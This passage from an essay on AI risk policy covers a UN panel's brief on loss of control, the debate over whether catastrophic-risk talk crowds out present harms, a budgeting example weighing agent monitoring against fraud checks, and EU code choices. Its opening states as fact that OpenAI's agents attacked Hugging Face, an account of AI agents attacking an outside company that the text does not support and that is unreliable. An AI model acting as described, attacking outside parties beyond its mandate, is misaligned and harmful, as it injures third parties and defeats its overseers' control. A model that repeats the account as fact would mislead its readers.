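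Ten days after the report's release, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the panel devoted its first thematic brief to misalignment and the loss of human control. It published an unedited version as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), a local failure could spread across borders, so countries may have to treat AI safety as a shared security problem rather than leave it to each company's management.

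The panel had good scientific reasons to write about the breach. Nobody had long experience of large groups of AI agents attacking outside companies, so a single attack could justify a large change of opinion. By contrast, when American scientific advisers ranked oil spills low in 1990, soon after the Exxon Valdez disaster, they had decades of experience with spills, and one more told them little about the general risk.

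A panel that chooses its subjects in response to events will still favour harms that happen on a particular day. If AI put 1,000 people out of work every day, 365,000 would lose their jobs in a year, but no single day would stand out as a reason to write a brief. The unequal distribution of computing power has no such day either. The panel could correct for this by choosing some subjects in advance and leaving room for emergencies.

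The UN separates giving advice from urging action, at least formally, and the panel leaves the urging to others. When the panel launched its July findings, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments not to wait. In the UN (2026) announcement, he urged leaders to use the shared evidence to act together. Neither the findings nor his appeal is binding, so a government could agree with the whole brief and still spend its money on other priorities.

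### Does catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Many critics think talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the damage AI is already doing. In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored the exploitation of workers, the mass use of other people's data, and the concentration of power in a few companies. On this view, a company benefits when politicians discuss a future superintelligence instead of how the company treats its workers or whom its products discriminate against.

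People who worry about catastrophe reply that concern about one risk need not reduce concern about another. Someone who learns that a chatbot might help a terrorist still cares about a chatbot that discriminates. Many precautions also address both kinds of risk. Independent testing can reveal bias as well as an ability to write malicious code, and the EU's incident reports cover infringements of rights as well as cyberattacks. They add that it is too late to start preparing for a disaster after it has happened.

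Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the critics' claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or emphasised its benefits. They then asked participants how much various risks worried them.

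The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more. Random assignment makes this fairly strong evidence against the idea that alarming headlines distract their readers from immediate harms.

The experiments are weaker evidence about governments. An agency with 50 testers has to divide them between biological weapons and bias, whereas a participant can give both kinds of risk the highest score. The experiments also measured opinions soon after people had read some headlines. They did not follow editors choosing between two stories over several years, or officials drawing up a budget. A direct test would be to count how many staff agencies assign to each risk, and compare agencies that took up catastrophic risks early with similar ones that did so later.

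The EU code shows why even documented cases are hard to interpret. Its drafters removed discrimination from the main list because it didn't meet their test of frontier capabilities, which they based on their reading of the Act's definition. The change can look like displacement because weapons and loss of control stayed, but no new catastrophic risk was added and the list became shorter. Displacement is easier to see in Britain, where the government announced its focus on security and the end of any focus on bias together. But the government made that choice itself, and there is no sign that worry about rogue AI forced it to.

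### What the next million buys

Even a perfect ranking by severity would not tell a finance minister how to divide a budget. She also needs to know how likely each harm is, how far a programme would reduce it, and what the programme costs. A simple measure combines these:

value per dollar = loss if the harm occurs × reduction in its probability ÷ cost

In an invented example, a misaligned system has a 10% chance of causing $500 billion in losses, and fraud with cloned voices has a 20% chance of causing $20 billion. The expected losses are $50 billion and $4 billion, so misalignment is by far the larger risk. A minister has three proposals.

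| Proposal | Cost | Change in probability | Expected loss prevented | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice checks at banks | $100 million | 20% to 10% | $2 billion | $20 |
| Basic monitoring of AI agents | $100 million | 10% to 9.8% | $1 billion | $10 |
| A large alignment programme, added to the monitoring | $1.9 billion | 9.8% to 9.5% | $1.5 billion | $0.79 |

She should pay for the voice checks first, although fraud is the smaller risk, and then for the monitoring. On these figures, the large programme costs more than it saves. If she had spent the whole $2.1 billion on the most severe risk, she would have funded the weakest proposal and left the best one unfunded.

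The result depends on the accuracy of the estimates. The large programme would break even if it cut the probability by 0.38 percentage points instead of 0.3, and no expert can estimate the reduction that precisely. The measure also leaves out what researchers might learn from the programme. If they found a way to detect hidden goals in a model, every later programme would become cheaper. Governments that fund only what already works will therefore neglect the risks with no known remedy, which may include the most dangerous ones.

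The EU drafters' preference for risks that companies could already assess has the same weakness. They did not publish a comparison of costs, but the final code allows a rough one. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. If a team of five spent that long testing each model for discrimination, and ten companies each released two models a year, the work would take 2,000 person-days, or about nine full-time staff across the whole industry. The cost of testing alone was therefore a poor reason to leave discrimination off the main list. Correcting any bias the tests found, or employing officials to check the results, might cost much more.
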